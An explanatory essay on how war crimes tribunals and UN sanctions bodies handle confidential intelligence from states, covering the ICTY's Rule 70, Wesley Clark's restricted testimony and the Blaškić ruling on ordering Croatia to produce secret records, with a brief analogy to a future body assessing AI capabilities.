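# Confidential state-supplied information in international tribunals and UN sanctions panels

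## States' secrets and the international bodies that need them

International courts and United Nations investigators often need information that only governments hold, such as intercepted calls, satellite photographs and army orders. Governments hand over some of it in confidence and withhold the rest. Since the 1990s, judges, diplomats and intelligence officers have worked out rules for handling this information, mostly in war crimes courts but also in the UN's sanctions system. The rules govern who may see a state's secrets and what a court may conclude from them or from their absence.

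The courts need information from states because they have no police or intelligence service. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried people for crimes committed in the Balkan wars of the 1990s. Its appeal judges wrote in the *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (1997) that it had to turn to states to investigate crimes, collect evidence and have suspects arrested. Military papers mattered most. To convict a commander for what his troops did, prosecutors have to show who answered to whom and how much the commander knew. The documents that could settle this are in army archives, and they may also clear him. *The Fire Underneath* (Brenner-Beck, 2025) observes that much of the evidence in such cases touches the core security interests of states.

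Prosecutors at Nuremberg could get evidence more easily than those at a modern tribunal, which may open its first case while the war is still going on. Germany had surrendered unconditionally, and the lawyer Ruth Wedgwood points out that the Allies held the captured Nazi archives and, as occupiers, could reach witnesses directly. Even so, *Standards of Admissibility for U.S. Intelligence as Evidence in International Criminal Proceedings* (Ripley, 2025) reports that the intelligence services did not share the German messages that Allied codebreakers had read during the war. Ripley also notes that the 2024 budget request for US national intelligence was $72.4 billion, more than the UN has spent on all international criminal tribunals combined since 1993.

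States have reasons to withhold information that have little to do with the accused. An enemy can work out from a photograph how good the camera is, and from an intercept which telephone to stop using. On 10 August 1995 Madeleine Albright, then US ambassador to the UN, showed the Security Council aerial images of mass graves of Bosnian Muslim prisoners. She said US intelligence was keeping sharper images to protect its "techniques and technology". Two years earlier American officials had let a UN commission look at images of a massacre in Brčko, on condition that it did not copy, keep or publish them. David Crane, a former lawyer at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who became the first chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, told Ripley that the United States will sometimes "even allow someone to go free" rather than let the world know what it can do. Agencies must also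 consider their allies and informants, and intelligence officers tend to think information loses value the more widely it is shared.

Fear of exposure only partly explains why states withhold information. *War Crimes* (Carnegie and Carson 2020), a study of what the United States gave the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, found that promises of confidentiality brought out a good deal of intelligence when Washington had a political interest in the prosecution. Stephen Rapp, a former prosecutor at the Rwanda tribunal, told Ripley that he could not recall receiving anything of value there and that the United States always answered requests by saying it did not have the information. A prosecutor has no good way of checking such an answer. A government may also call a record secret because disclosure would hurt it in another court. Sources in Belgrade and The Hague told the Institute for War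 and Peace Reporting (IWPR) that this was why Serbia and Montenegro asked the ICTY to protect the archive of its defence council.

A body that accepts secret information also takes a risk, because the state chooses what to send. In the 1990s the UN's peacekeeping department ran a small research unit that drew on the intelligence services of member states. Ripley, relying on the scholar Walter Dorn, reports that US agencies appear to have given the department false information about how many refugees remained in camps in eastern Zaire.

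An international body that had to decide whether an AI system had reached an agreed capability threshold (a "capability body") would face the same problem. States and companies would hold much of the best evidence, such as internal test results or what one government had learned about another's programme, and they would have security and commercial reasons not to release it.

### The courts and the sanctions bodies

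The UN Security Council created the ICTY in 1993. The tribunal judged individuals, not states, and had indicted 161 people by the time it closed on 31 December 2017, according to UN News' *Curtain falls on UN tribunal’s 24-year history of fighting impunity*. Article 29 of its statute obliged every UN member to obey its orders, including orders to produce documents, so its powers over evidence were unusually strong on paper. Ripley's claim that no international requirement compels any state to give information to an international court is therefore too sweeping as a statement of the ICTY's law, but it is closer to the truth about enforcement, because the tribunal could not punish a state that disobeyed. It could make a formal finding of disobedience and report it to the Security Council, which would decide "whether or not to take any action", according to the ICTY press release *Subpoena issue*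 (1997). By October 1997 the tribunal's president had made five such reports, and the Council had normally replied with a statement.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court in The Hague, created by a treaty called the Rome Statute. It tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. As the ICC's *The crimes* explains, the court has no police force and depends on states to make arrests. The treaty had 125 member states in 2026, according to the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*. Members must cooperate with investigations, but there is a large exception. Under Article 93 of the treaty, reprinted in CJAD's *National security*, a member may refuse to hand over documents or evidence that relate to its national security. States outside the treaty have no general duty to help the court.

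The United States is one of these, and its relations with the court have become much worse. On 9 October 2026 it imposed sanctions on the ICC as an institution, a step discussed in *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026). Earlier sanctions had targeted the court's elected officials. The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties, through which the member states oversee the court, has called for the new measures to be revoked immediately. The United States may have more intelligence to offer than any other government, but for now it is unlikely to help.

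The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, decides legal disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It cannot try individuals. A state that withholds evidence is usually a party to the case, so its refusal is more revealing than an outside state's would be. The court may call on a state to produce a document but has little power to enforce the request. In 1997, the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia noted that the relevant article of the ICJ's statute is not worded in mandatory terms. They cited the Corfu Channel case of the 1940s, in which Britain refused to produce naval documents, citing "naval secrecy", and the ICJ only took note of the refusal.

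The Special Tribunal for Lebanon had a much narrower task. The Security Council established it in 2007, at the Lebanese government's request, to try those responsible for the assassination of former prime minister Rafik Hariri and for related attacks. It judged individuals, could try them in their absence, and closed at the end of 2023. Lebanon had a duty to cooperate with it, while other states helped voluntarily. Perhaps for that reason, its rules went further than those of most other courts in protecting state secrets. Ripley notes that, to protect a state's security, its judges could exclude the public or hear a witness whose identity remained hidden.

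The Security Council's sanctions system works without courts. A committee of the Council administers each set of sanctions, and a panel of experts, a small group of investigators, may assist it by looking into breaches and reporting on the states, companies and people involved. Ten panels and similar teams were at work in 2016, according to the United Nations' *From adjudicating international crimes to reviewing delisting requests by individuals and entities*, a talk by Catherine Marchi-Uhel. The Council asks states to cooperate with the panels, but a panel cannot order anyone to testify or open a file. Its findings are not binding, and they have legal consequences only if the committee, the Council or a government acts on its report.

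Marchi-Uhel was then the Ombudsperson for the set of these sanctions aimed at ISIL and Al-Qaida. The Ombudsperson independently reviews requests from people and organisations to be removed from the sanctions list. The office, which opened in 2010, gathers information from states, hears the applicant and makes a recommendation to the committee. The Council strongly urges states to give the Ombudsperson relevant information, including confidential information, but she cannot compel them to. By the time of the talk, 17 states had agreed on arrangements to give her access to confidential material.

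### Four things that can happen to a secret

In a hypothetical case, a general is on trial for ordering his troops to kill the men of a village. A distant country, Norland, intercepted the telephone call in which he gave the order and now has to decide what to do with the recording.

Norland can give the recording to the prosecutors purely as a lead, which they may use to find other evidence but may not rely on. From the call they learn the date and the name of a transport unit. They trace two drivers who heard the order themselves, and the drivers testify. The judges may never learn that a recording exists. Article 93 of the Rome Statute provides for this kind of arrangement, as did the ICTY's earlier Rule 70. Under both, the provider, here Norland, must consent before anyone passes the information on or puts it in evidence.

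Norland might instead let the court use the recording in evidence, under conditions. It could send a transcript with the location of its listening post blacked out, and insist that the judges hear the evidence *in camera*, meaning in a session closed to the public. The general and his lawyers could still attend and argue that the voice is not his. Something like this happened in the trial of the former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević. Washington was insisting on closed sessions for former senior officials, and IWPR's *Hague Witness Security Concerns* describes how the judges accepted confidentiality conditions for testimony linked to a government they did not name.

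An arrangement that lets the judges but not the general read the transcript is far harder to defend. It may involve a one-sided (*ex parte*) hearing, where Norland or the prosecutors can explain the recording with nobody there to contradict them. At the ICTY, judges could hold such a hearing to test whether a state's claim to secrecy was genuine. Even this troubled Geoffrey Nice, who had prosecuted Milošević and who, in IWPR's *Ex-Prosecutor Calls for Tribunal Reform*, calls the private hearings that states could obtain "a real systemic problem". Deciding the case itself on material that the accused has never seen is a bigger step. The Ombudsperson's procedure allows for this, since she may take into account confidential information that its provider will not let her show the applicant.

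Norland can also keep the recording to itself. The court may ask for the recording and be refused, or it may never learn that the recording exists.

Now suppose that in the recording the general instead tells his officers to let the villagers leave unharmed. The recording is now exculpatory material, meaning that it tends to show innocence, reduce guilt or weaken the case against the accused. Prosecutors ordinarily have to give such material to the defence. Disclosure means giving an accused person or state what the investigating side holds, and the ICC prosecutor must disclose exonerating as well as incriminating evidence. But if Norland supplied the recording only as a lead, the prosecutors have promised not to show it to anyone. Unless Norland releases them from that promise, they cannot both keep it and fulfil their duty to the general. A conflict of this kind halted the ICC's first trial.

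Secrecy also makes it hard to know how much support a claim has. Corroboration means support from a source independent of the first. The two drivers corroborate the recording because they heard the order themselves. If Norland shares its recording with an ally, and the ally then tells the court that the general gave the order, the judges seem to have two sources but have only one. They could discover this by asking where each report came from, but that is what intelligence services are least willing to reveal. Marchi-Uhel said in 2016 that states often gave her summaries and that she rarely learned the source.

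When a party withholds evidence, judges may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the evidence would have damaged that party's case. This is reasonable at the ICJ, where the state that refuses is often the state accused. It suits the general's trial badly because Norland is not the defendant, and holding its silence against the general would help convict him for Norland's refusal. The Rome Statute allows judges to respond to a refusal on security grounds by drawing whatever inference about a fact is "appropriate in the circumstances", without specifying which side the inference should favour.

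How much a secret can help a case depends on the standard of proof, which is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before a body may accept it. The ICC can convict only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to give a "reasonable and credible basis" for keeping a name on the list. Her office justifies this lower standard by saying the sanctions are meant to prevent, not punish. An unsourced summary from Norland's intelligence service would hardly be enough to convict the general, but a similar summary could help keep someone's bank accounts frozen if the Ombudsperson found it credible.

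## Information given to ICTY prosecutors in confidence under Rule 70

ICTY prosecutors could promise a government that they would not share its information without its consent. Rule 70 of the tribunal's Rules of Procedure and Evidence, which the judges wrote and amended, gave that promise legal force. The judges first used the rule to protect leads. By 2003 the United States was relying on it to set terms for questioning a witness at trial, and judges came to disagree about how far a state could set such terms before the trial became unfair.

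### The paragraphs and their dates

As adopted in February 1994, Rule 70 had a single paragraph, now (A), which exempts each side's internal reports and memoranda from disclosure and has little to do with states. The judges added paragraph (B) in October 1994, paragraphs (C), (D), (E) and (G) in October 1995, and paragraph (F) in July 1997. The ICTY's *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002), the appeal ruling on which most later case law depends, gives the dates and the full text.

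Under paragraph (B), prosecutors may not disclose information they received in confidence and used solely to generate new evidence, or reveal its origin, unless the provider consents. Rule 70 never allowed them to put evidence before the judges while hiding it from the accused. If the imaginary state of Norland gave its recording on these terms and later agreed to let it into evidence, the prosecutors would therefore have to disclose it to the general first.

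The judges wrote paragraph (B) to encourage states and others, such as humanitarian organisations working in the war zone, to help prosecutors. Article 54(3)(e) of the Rome Statute, the ICC's rule on confidential leads, was later modelled on it.

Prosecutors who want to use the information itself at trial need more than protection for leads. A government that agrees to release one document may fear that the judges will then demand the rest of the file. Paragraph (C) addresses this fear. Once the provider has consented and the prosecutors have chosen to present its material, the judges may not order either side to produce additional evidence from the same provider. They also may not summon the provider or its representative to obtain more. If the prosecutors hold three of Norland's recordings and Norland releases one, the judges cannot order them to produce the other two.

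Paragraph (D) allows a witness who brings the information to court to decline, on grounds of confidentiality, to answer any question about it or its origin. If an officer from Norland testifies about the recording, the defence can ask how Norland identified the general's voice, but the judges cannot make the officer reply.

Paragraphs (E) and (G) protect the accused. Under (E), he keeps his right to challenge the prosecution's evidence, subject only to the limits in (C) and (D). Under (G), the judges can still exclude evidence if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighs its probative value (how far it helps to prove a fact). They cannot force the officer from Norland to answer, but they can exclude all his testimony on that ground.

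Paragraph (F) allows the same protection for information that a provider gives to the defence. Prosecutors have the protection automatically, but an accused person must apply for it, and the judges may grant it for specific information if doing so is in the interests of justice.

In 1997, the trial judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, explained the purpose of the 1995 additions. Without them, the judges wrote, certain information would have been withheld by its providers or been unusable because of its origin or confidential nature.

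### The Milošević rulings of 2002

In the spring of 2002, prosecutors in the Milošević trial wanted to call an official of a foreign government. The published rulings redact the government's name and do not identify the witness. *Testimony by U.S. General Before the ICTY* (2004), a note published by the American Society of International Law, reports that the tribunal later identified him as Wesley Clark, the American general who commanded NATO's forces during the Kosovo war of 1999. This does not quite fit with an October 2003 order that added Clark to the witness list and cited the 2002 appeal ruling as a precedent.

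The ICTY's *Public Version of the Confidential Decision on the Prosecution's Motion* (2002) says that the prosecutors asked for a government representative to be in the courtroom. Under their proposal, both their own questions and Milošević's cross-examination would stay within the scope of an outline that the government had approved. In June they told the judges that the government would not authorise the testimony unless the court first ordered that government lawyers could attend and advise the witness.

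Milošević was defending himself, so the judges had appointed independent lawyers as *amici curiae* (friends of the court) to help ensure a fair trial. One of them objected that Rule 70 was not a "policy instrument" for letting a third party control which evidence the court admitted.

On 25 July 2002, the Trial Chamber held that Rule 70 did not cover the testimony. It read the phrase in paragraph (B) about information used "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence" as also governing paragraphs (C) and (D), and it was not satisfied that the government had supplied this witness as a lead. The judges also said that the prosecutors were offering a witness rather than information, that the prosecutors could have found him without the government's help, and that he corroborated evidence they already had.

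The judges then gave the government most of what it wanted. They held that states have legitimate security concerns and drew on the Rome Statute and earlier ICTY trials, though they admitted that the tribunal had no settled practice. In 1997 the judges in the Blaškić case had applied Rule 70 to a government-approved witness. In 1999 another bench doubted that the rule covered a serving diplomat but granted similar protection. The Milošević judges ordered the prosecutors to leave confidential information out of their questions and barred Milošević from going beyond the subjects the prosecutors had covered. He could challenge the witness's credibility only if the answers would not risk revealing confidential information. Two government representatives could attend.

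The government still appealed, complaining that the trial judges had removed the rule's protection without first hearing from it. It also feared for all the other interviewees and documents it had supplied on the same understanding. If judges could withdraw the protection afterwards, it said, Rule 70 was "a dead letter". The government did not argue that these measures were weaker than Rule 70 in this instance, but the prosecutors pointed out that they lacked paragraph (C)'s ban on orders for further evidence. Governments also have good reason to prefer protection under the rules, because another bench might refuse to grant such measures.

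On 23 October 2002 the ICTY's Appeals Chamber reversed the decision, relying mainly on the text of the rule. Paragraphs (C) and (D) apply when the provider has consented and the prosecutors present its material in court. By then the material is itself evidence, so the prosecutors are no longer using it solely to find new evidence. If the phrase in paragraph (B) also governed paragraphs (C) and (D), those paragraphs could never apply. The Chamber therefore concluded that they protect any information a provider gave in confidence.

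The appeal judges also found that the trial judges had misread paragraph (B) by asking whether the government provided the information solely as a lead. The paragraph depends on how the prosecutors have used the information, whatever the government's purpose in providing it.

They also rejected the trial judges' three other reasons:

- Testimony can be protected information, since paragraph (C) expressly mentions it. When a government makes a knowledgeable person available in confidence, the rule covers what that person tells the prosecutors as well as the person's identity.
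- It makes no difference that the prosecutors might have found the witness without help. The government may still have provided him in confidence.
- The same goes for corroboration. A statement can support evidence that the prosecutors already have and still be confidential.

Judges therefore apply one narrow, objective test, which is whether the provider in fact gave the information in confidence. To decide, they may look at the information itself or a marking on a document, ask the provider to confirm, or even rely on "the mere assertion of the Prosecutor". If there is doubt, they should invite the prosecutor and the provider to supply evidence and let the provider make written submissions.

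The textual argument is strong, because the trial judges' reading left two paragraphs without effect. The accompanying test is weak, however, because judges can check only whether someone promised secrecy, not whether the information deserved it. A prosecutor and a government who both want the protection could bring almost any conversation under the rule, including one about events that the witness has already described in public. The appeal judges recognised the danger of abuse and pointed to two safeguards, the judges' limited power to check how the rule is used and their power to exclude evidence under paragraph (G). Because the first power is so narrow, an accused person has to rely mainly on the second.

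### How much control the provider keeps

A state's control under Rule 70 extended to information it gave the defence. Dragoljub Ojdanić, a Yugoslav general accused of crimes in Kosovo, asked the United States for any intercepts of his conversations from the first half of 1999. The United States offered some information under Rule 70. He refused the offer because the United States could then have stopped him from using the information at trial, and he obtained a binding order instead. In the *Decision on Request of the United States of America for Review* (2006), the ICTY's appeal judges ruled that the order was an error. They held that a party could not bypass a state's offer of help just because it disliked Rule 70's conditions.

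The ruling confirmed that a provider does not have to justify secrecy on national security or any other grounds. The provider also decides whether the recipient may use its information only as a lead or also as evidence. The United States argued that even a yes or no answer to Ojdanić would have revealed whether it could intercept particular people in particular places, since a no would have confirmed either that it could not or that someone's countermeasures had worked.

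The appeal judges said that states should not treat Rule 70 as "a blanket right to withhold" documents that a trial needs. They suggested in a footnote that, if a state refused consent, the party holding the material might show it to the judges in a closed hearing without the other party. Prosecutors could use the same procedure for exculpatory material that the state would not release. The judges could not order the state to let the material into evidence, but they could take whatever other measures justice required, which the footnote does not specify.

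Providers must also consent before Rule 70 material from one case is disclosed to the accused in another. In 2009 the appeal judges held that Momčilo Perišić, an accused general, could see such material from another general's case only if its providers agreed. In 2019, in the appeal of the wartime Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the judges repeated that the provider has no burden to substantiate its concerns. The burden is on the trial judges, who must weigh the value of the information against the fairness of the trial. Both rulings appear in *Rule 70 material*, from the case-law database of the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the ICTY's unfinished work.

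### Clark's testimony against Milošević

After the appeal ruling, prosecutors in the Milošević trial were entitled to claim Rule 70's protection for witnesses. On 10 October 2003, the day they agreed on the terms with the US government, they applied to call Clark. He had helped to negotiate the 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, and had met Milošević more than 100 times.

The ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution's Application for a Witness Pursuant to Rule 70 (B)* (2003) granted the application on 30 October, with these conditions:

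- **Public access.** The prosecutors had asked for a temporary closed session throughout. The judges formally kept the session open, but they closed the public gallery and delayed the broadcast by 48 hours instead of the usual 30 minutes.
- **US review.** During the delay, US officials could review the transcript and ask the judges to remove passages that would harm American national interests. The judges would decide on these requests before releasing the recording.
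- **Private session.** Clark could give the evidence in seven paragraphs of a written summary entirely in private, and the United States could ask for more to be treated in the same way.
- **US representatives.** Two could sit in the courtroom.
- **Questions.** Both sides had to keep to the contents of the summary. Milošević and the *amici* could go further only if the US government agreed beforehand.

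The prosecutors had filed the summary for the judges alone, so the *amici* had to respond before seeing it. They argued that the court should close its sessions only for truly confidential evidence. They also proposed that the United States send officials authorized to make decisions on the spot, so the court could deal with sensitive points as they arose. The judges did not adopt the proposal, but they ordered the prosecutors to disclose the summary at once.

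Clark testified on 15 and 16 December. His most important evidence concerned a conversation with Milošević in August 1995, a month after Bosnian Serb forces under General Ratko Mladić massacred thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. IWPR's *Clark Says Milosevic Had Foreknowledge of Srebrenica, Intention to Kill Albanians* reports Clark's testimony that he asked Milošević why, if he had so much influence over the Bosnian Serbs, he had allowed Mladić to kill all those people, and that Milošević replied, "I warned Mladic not to do this, but he didn't listen to me."

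Clark took the remark to mean that Milošević had known about the massacre in advance. IWPR notes that it could also help the defence, because it suggests that Milošević had tried to prevent the killings. Milošević told the court that the two men had not discussed Srebrenica. Clark had made notes at the time and told others about the exchange, but much still depended on whether the judges believed him. The limits on cross-examination therefore mattered more than they would have for a witness called only to authenticate a document.

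The judges let Milošević question Clark only on subjects the prosecutors had raised, although he could usually ask a prosecution witness any relevant question. The prosecutors had not asked about events after NATO began bombing, so Milošević could not ask about the air campaign, which Clark had commanded. Judge Richard May told him he could call his own witnesses about it later.

The judges did not apply the limits rigidly. Judge May let Milošević question NATO's authority to use force. Milošević also read out a remark by Hugh Shelton, the top US military officer during the Kosovo war, that Clark had left his command early because of "integrity and character issues". Clark answered with a tribute from a former US defence secretary. The court then delayed its adjournment for a few minutes to wait for a fax from Bill Clinton, and Clark read the former president's praise into the record. The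 fax was almost certainly not in the summary that Washington had approved two months earlier.

In February 2006 Steven Kay and Gillian Higgins, the lawyers whom the court had assigned to Milošević against his will, asked to question Clark again. According to IWPR, they complained that the prosecution and the US government had "structured the appearance of General Clark" so that only issues helpful to the prosecution came up. The ICTY's *Order on Request of the United States of America for Leave* (2006) shows that they also wanted the judges to change the 2003 terms, and that the judges allowed the United States to respond. According to a later ICTY decision, Milošević was still pressing for an answer on 27 February. He died on 11 March, and the trial ended without a judgment.

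### The refusal to hear Clark in 2007

Iain Bonomy was one of the three judges who dealt with the request to recall Clark. By the end of 2006 he was presiding over the trial of Milan Milutinović, a former president of Serbia, and five other senior figures accused of crimes in Kosovo. The prosecutors asked to add Clark to their witness list in December, five months after the trial opened. The United States insisted on the conditions from the Milošević trial and also wanted questions limited to matters concerning Kosovo.

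The trial judges refused on 16 February 2007, for reasons set out in the ICTY's *Deuxième décision relative à la demande d'autorisation de modifier la liste* (2007), the French version of the ruling. The prosecutors had assumed that the protection granted in 2003 carried over to the new trial. The judges replied that a provider and a party may agree on any conditions, but each bench must decide whether those conditions are compatible with a fair trial in the case before it.

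They could accept most of the 2003 terms, but they objected to the limit on the subjects of cross-examination and to the requirement that the defence get the US government's permission to go beyond it. They said these conditions would give the provider control that belonged to the judges.

According to the ruling, the agreed list of topics would have restricted how defence lawyers could test a witness, which they often do by comparing what he says in court with what he has said elsewhere, perhaps on another subject. It would also have restricted their use of cross-examination to draw out evidence supporting their own case, which the tribunal's rules allowed. Having to ask for permission would have meant revealing in advance what they planned to ask, which the rules did not require.

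The judges also doubted that the restrictions protected much. Clark had written a book about the war, given interviews and run for president. Defence counsel argued that if journalists and voters could question him for eight years, a defence team should be able to as well. As far as the judges knew, the United States had never objected to his public statements. They thought he could handle difficult questions, and that two legally qualified US representatives in the courtroom could speak up when a sensitive point arose. This was close to what the *amici* had proposed in 2003.

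The judges were also concerned about how the trial would appear. Clark had commanded one side in the conflict and would be testifying against men from the other. They wrote that a neutral observer would think a trial unfair if Clark's own government controlled his cross-examination. If the prosecution lost his evidence as a result, they considered that perhaps the inevitable and legitimate consequence of relying on Rule 70. They would consider a new application if circumstances changed fundamentally.

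On appeal, the prosecutors argued that the judges had acted too early. They said that Clark had not yet refused to answer any questions and that the defence was still negotiating with the US government over wider cross-examination. In their view, the judges should have heard him first, assessed any actual harm, and then given his testimony less weight or excluded it. They cited the Martić case, in which the appeal judges had assessed restrictions on cross-examination in light of the proceedings as a whole.

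The Appeals Chamber rejected this on 20 April in the ICTY's *Décision relative à l'appel interlocutoire interjeté contre la deuxième décision* (2007). Paragraphs (C) and (D) limit judges only after they have decided to admit the testimony. Before that, they may weigh the provider's conditions against the value of the evidence and refuse to hear the witness if the unfairness would substantially outweigh that value. In the official English text, quoted in the IRMCT's *Interaction between Rules 89(D) and 70(G)*, the Chamber adds that deference to states "does not go so far as to supersede" the judges' authority over the trial. Martić was different because the witness had died unexpectedly before the defence finished questioning him, so the judges there were not deciding whether to admit future testimony.

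The prosecutors had a reasonable point about paragraph (D), because nobody can know in advance which questions a witness will decline. But the conditions on Clark's testimony excluded whole subjects before he testified, so the judges could see what the defence would lose without hearing him first.

The appeal judges also explained how asking for permission would harm the defence, in a passage quoted in the IRMCT's *Restriction of scope of testimony under Rule 70*. The defence would have to tell the US government which new subject it wanted to raise. The government would then have to tell Clark he was free to answer, which would give him time to prepare. The prosecutors had said these exchanges would be kept from them, but the defence would still lose the element of surprise.

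The appeal judges asked only whether the trial judges had made a clear error in using their discretion, so the decision did not make such conditions unlawful in every trial. They did not overrule the 2003 order, and they declined to decide a broader defence argument that Rule 70 gives providers no right to make a witness's appearance depend on general limits to the testimony.

Three of the five appeal judges had also sat on the 2002 appeal, and the two rulings are compatible. A government can easily bring its information under Rule 70 and can insist on its terms, but the judges do not have to accept evidence on those terms. In July 2007 the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges took the same approach in a case about the testimony of a former US ambassador, Robert Flaten, ruling that judges had to assess the effect on fairness before the restrictions could apply.

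### Whether a state could edit the record

The United States could ask for deletions from the public record of Clark's testimony, but the judges decided on them, and Milošević had heard the evidence in court whatever the public later saw. The common criticism that these arrangements let a state edit the record of a trial is therefore overstated as applied to that public record.

The criticism is much stronger for the evidence that reached the judges. Washington approved the summary, and the defence needed Washington's agreement to go beyond it. Paragraph (C) stopped the judges from using their powers to obtain the rest from the same provider. A government could therefore supply an account that was accurate but misleading because of what it left out. The accused might find the missing facts elsewhere, but he would first have to suspect they existed.

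The usual reply to concerns about states editing evidence is that without protection they would supply none. An ICTY trial chamber found in 2002 that it was "almost impossible to envisage" the tribunal doing its work without guarantees of confidentiality, and the appeal judges quoted that ruling with approval. The argument is convincing for leads and intercepts, because a government with the only recording of a conversation can decide whether prosecutors learn of it and on what terms.

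The argument is less convincing in Clark's case. According to IWPR, he wrote to the tribunal's chief prosecutor in 1998 offering to testify about the Srebrenica conversation. The evidence existed and the witness was willing, but the prosecutors needed his government's permission and accepted the restrictions to get it. Washington might well have refused without the restrictions, but refusing would have been as much a political choice as an effort to protect secrets.

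While the appeal in the Milutinović trial was pending, SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, reported that the prosecutors would go ahead with two other additional witnesses if the judges excluded Clark. In 2009 the trial judges, who had not heard Clark, convicted five of the six accused and acquitted Milutinović. Nobody can tell whether Clark's evidence would have changed any of those verdicts.

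The United States still attaches conditions of this kind. In November 2025 Clark testified in The Hague again, for the defence of Hashim Thaçi, a former president of Kosovo. Thaçi was on trial with three other former members of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) at the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, an internationally staffed court within Kosovo's justice system. Telegrafi's *It is limited to specified topics* reports that the US government authorised the testimony on condition that it was limited to certain subjects, and that neither side objected. Prishtina Insight reports that the court went into private session several times while he testified.

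Two US representatives also attended when James Rubin, a former US assistant secretary of state, testified in the same trial. Koha reports that one of them spoke up about questions on specific sources and intelligence officials' conclusions. *When Wesley Clark comes to the defence* reports that Clark told the court the KLA had been a "pretty rudimentary organisation" with no "command and control". His testimony was helpful to the men accused of leading it, and this time the prosecutors had to cross-examine him within limits his government had set.

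## Ordering a state to produce secret documents: the Blaškić decision

Rule 70 helps only when a government is willing to share information. ICTY judges could also order a government to produce documents. In 1997, in a dispute with Croatia, they held that a state must produce even its secret records, but that the tribunal could not punish a state that refused. In 2006 they limited this power for intelligence that one state had received from another.

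### The subpoena to Croatia

The dispute began with the prosecution of Blaškić, who had commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia. On 15 January 1997, after hearing only from the prosecutors, Judge Gabrielle Kirk McDonald subpoenaed military records from Croatia and its defence minister, Gojko Šušak. She also subpoenaed Bosnia and Herzegovina and the keeper of the archive of the Bosnian Croats' former defence ministry.

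Bosnia sent a representative to the first hearing to explain what it had done so far, but Croatia did not attend. According to the ICTY's *Decision on the Objection of the Republic of Croatia* (1997), Croatia had written to promise full cooperation "under the terms applicable to all states", but denied that the tribunal could subpoena a sovereign state or name a minister. It also claimed a right to tailor its help to protect its national security.

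Croatian representatives attended a second hearing. McDonald then suspended the subpoena so that the two sides could try to settle the matter informally, and Croatia handed over some of the documents. It said it was still looking for others, and that many of the rest did not exist or were impossible to provide because the request was so broad.

Blaškić's lawyers also wanted state records, and in February they asked for an order requiring Bosnia to produce exculpatory documents. A judge granted one in April. On 18 July a bench of three judges, including McDonald, reinstated the subpoena to Croatia and gave Croatia 30 days to comply, but Croatia appealed.

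### What the appeal judges decided

On 29 October 1997 the ICTY's appeal judges quashed the subpoena but held that they could still issue a binding order to any state, whether or not it had taken part in the war. Croatia had argued that the tribunal had jurisdiction only over individuals. The judges agreed that it could try only individuals, but said its power over states came from the Security Council. The Council had created the tribunal under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose obligations on all UN members to restore peace, and had told every state to obey the tribunal's orders.

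The judges could not call the order a subpoena, because in English-speaking legal systems that word usually means an order backed by a threat of punishment, and the tribunal had no power to punish states. They reserved subpoenas for private individuals.

The judges also ruled out orders to officials, such as Šušak, acting in their official capacity, because the state is responsible for what its officials do in office. They added that if a government has told its minister to withhold a document, summoning him to The Hague achieves nothing, because he cannot disobey that instruction. But if the government wants to cooperate and cannot make a defiant official hand over the papers, which the judges thought could well happen during a war or just after one, the tribunal could treat the official as a private person and punish him for contempt.

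Officials may also be witnesses. The judges imagined a colonel who overhears a general ordering the shelling of civilians. They could summon him if he was passing through on a routine transfer, but not if his government had sent him to inspect how the troops were behaving. This is odd, since the inspector would probably be the better witness.

Croatia's broadest claim was that each state decides for itself what its security requires. The judges replied that the article obliging states to cooperate contains no exception for security. The drafters could have written one, as they did elsewhere in the statute when they barred the tribunal from forcing an accused person to testify against himself. The judges also worried that a state that could withhold its military records at will might determine whether the accused was convicted. They criticised Australian and New Zealand laws that let those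 governments refuse requests harmful to their "sovereignty, security or national interests".

Croatia had more success with its complaint that the prosecutors were demanding whole categories of papers, as litigants do in American civil cases. The appeal judges said that a request must identify specific documents, explain why they are relevant, give the state enough time to comply and not be unduly onerous. A party could leave out a document's title, date or author if it explained why it did not know them.

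If a state still refused, the judges could only formally find that it had disobeyed and report this to the Security Council, without recommending a response. The appeal judges suggested that other states could then act together, for example by condemning the state or imposing economic sanctions. The tribunal's president had made five such reports by then, all over unexecuted arrest warrants, so there was no precedent for a refusal to produce documents. One of them, from September 1996, named Croatia.

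### How a judge would inspect a secret file

Having denied states a security exemption, the appeal judges suggested how a trial bench could examine sensitive documents without exposing them:

1. The judges consider whether the state is acting in good faith. They may take its record of helping or opposing the tribunal into account throughout.
2. The bench chooses one of its members to read the documents alone, which should reassure the state that they will not leak.
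3. If the documents are in neither English nor French, the state supplies certified translations with the originals, so that the tribunal's translators need not see them.
4. The judge examines the documents in a closed, one-sided hearing, and nobody makes a transcript.
5. The judge returns any document that is irrelevant, or whose relevance matters less than a legitimate security concern. The tribunal does not file it.
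6. The judge may let the state black out parts of the remaining documents. A senior official must sign an affidavit briefly explaining why.

A state could keep a document from the judge altogether only in an exceptional case. It had to be acting in good faith, and the exception covered only "one or two" documents that were both extremely sensitive and of little relevance to the trial. The responsible minister had to sign an affidavit that stated he had personally examined the document, summarised it, set out precisely why it mattered little to the trial, and gave the main reasons for withholding it. The judge could ask for a fuller affidavit or hear an explanation in private. If the judge was still not persuaded, he could ask the bench to find the state in breach and have the president report it to the Security Council.

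These were suggestions, and each trial bench could make other arrangements. They have two weaknesses. First, the judge who reads the file is also one of those trying the accused, and he has to decide what is relevant without help from the lawyers who asked for it. Lawyers who have worked on a case for years may recognise a name or date that means nothing to him. Second, when a state withholds a document completely, the only description of it is an affidavit from a minister in the government that wants it kept secret. The judge can check whether the affidavit is coherent and detailed, but not whether it is true, though it does make a named person responsible for the claim.

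### Rule 54 *bis*

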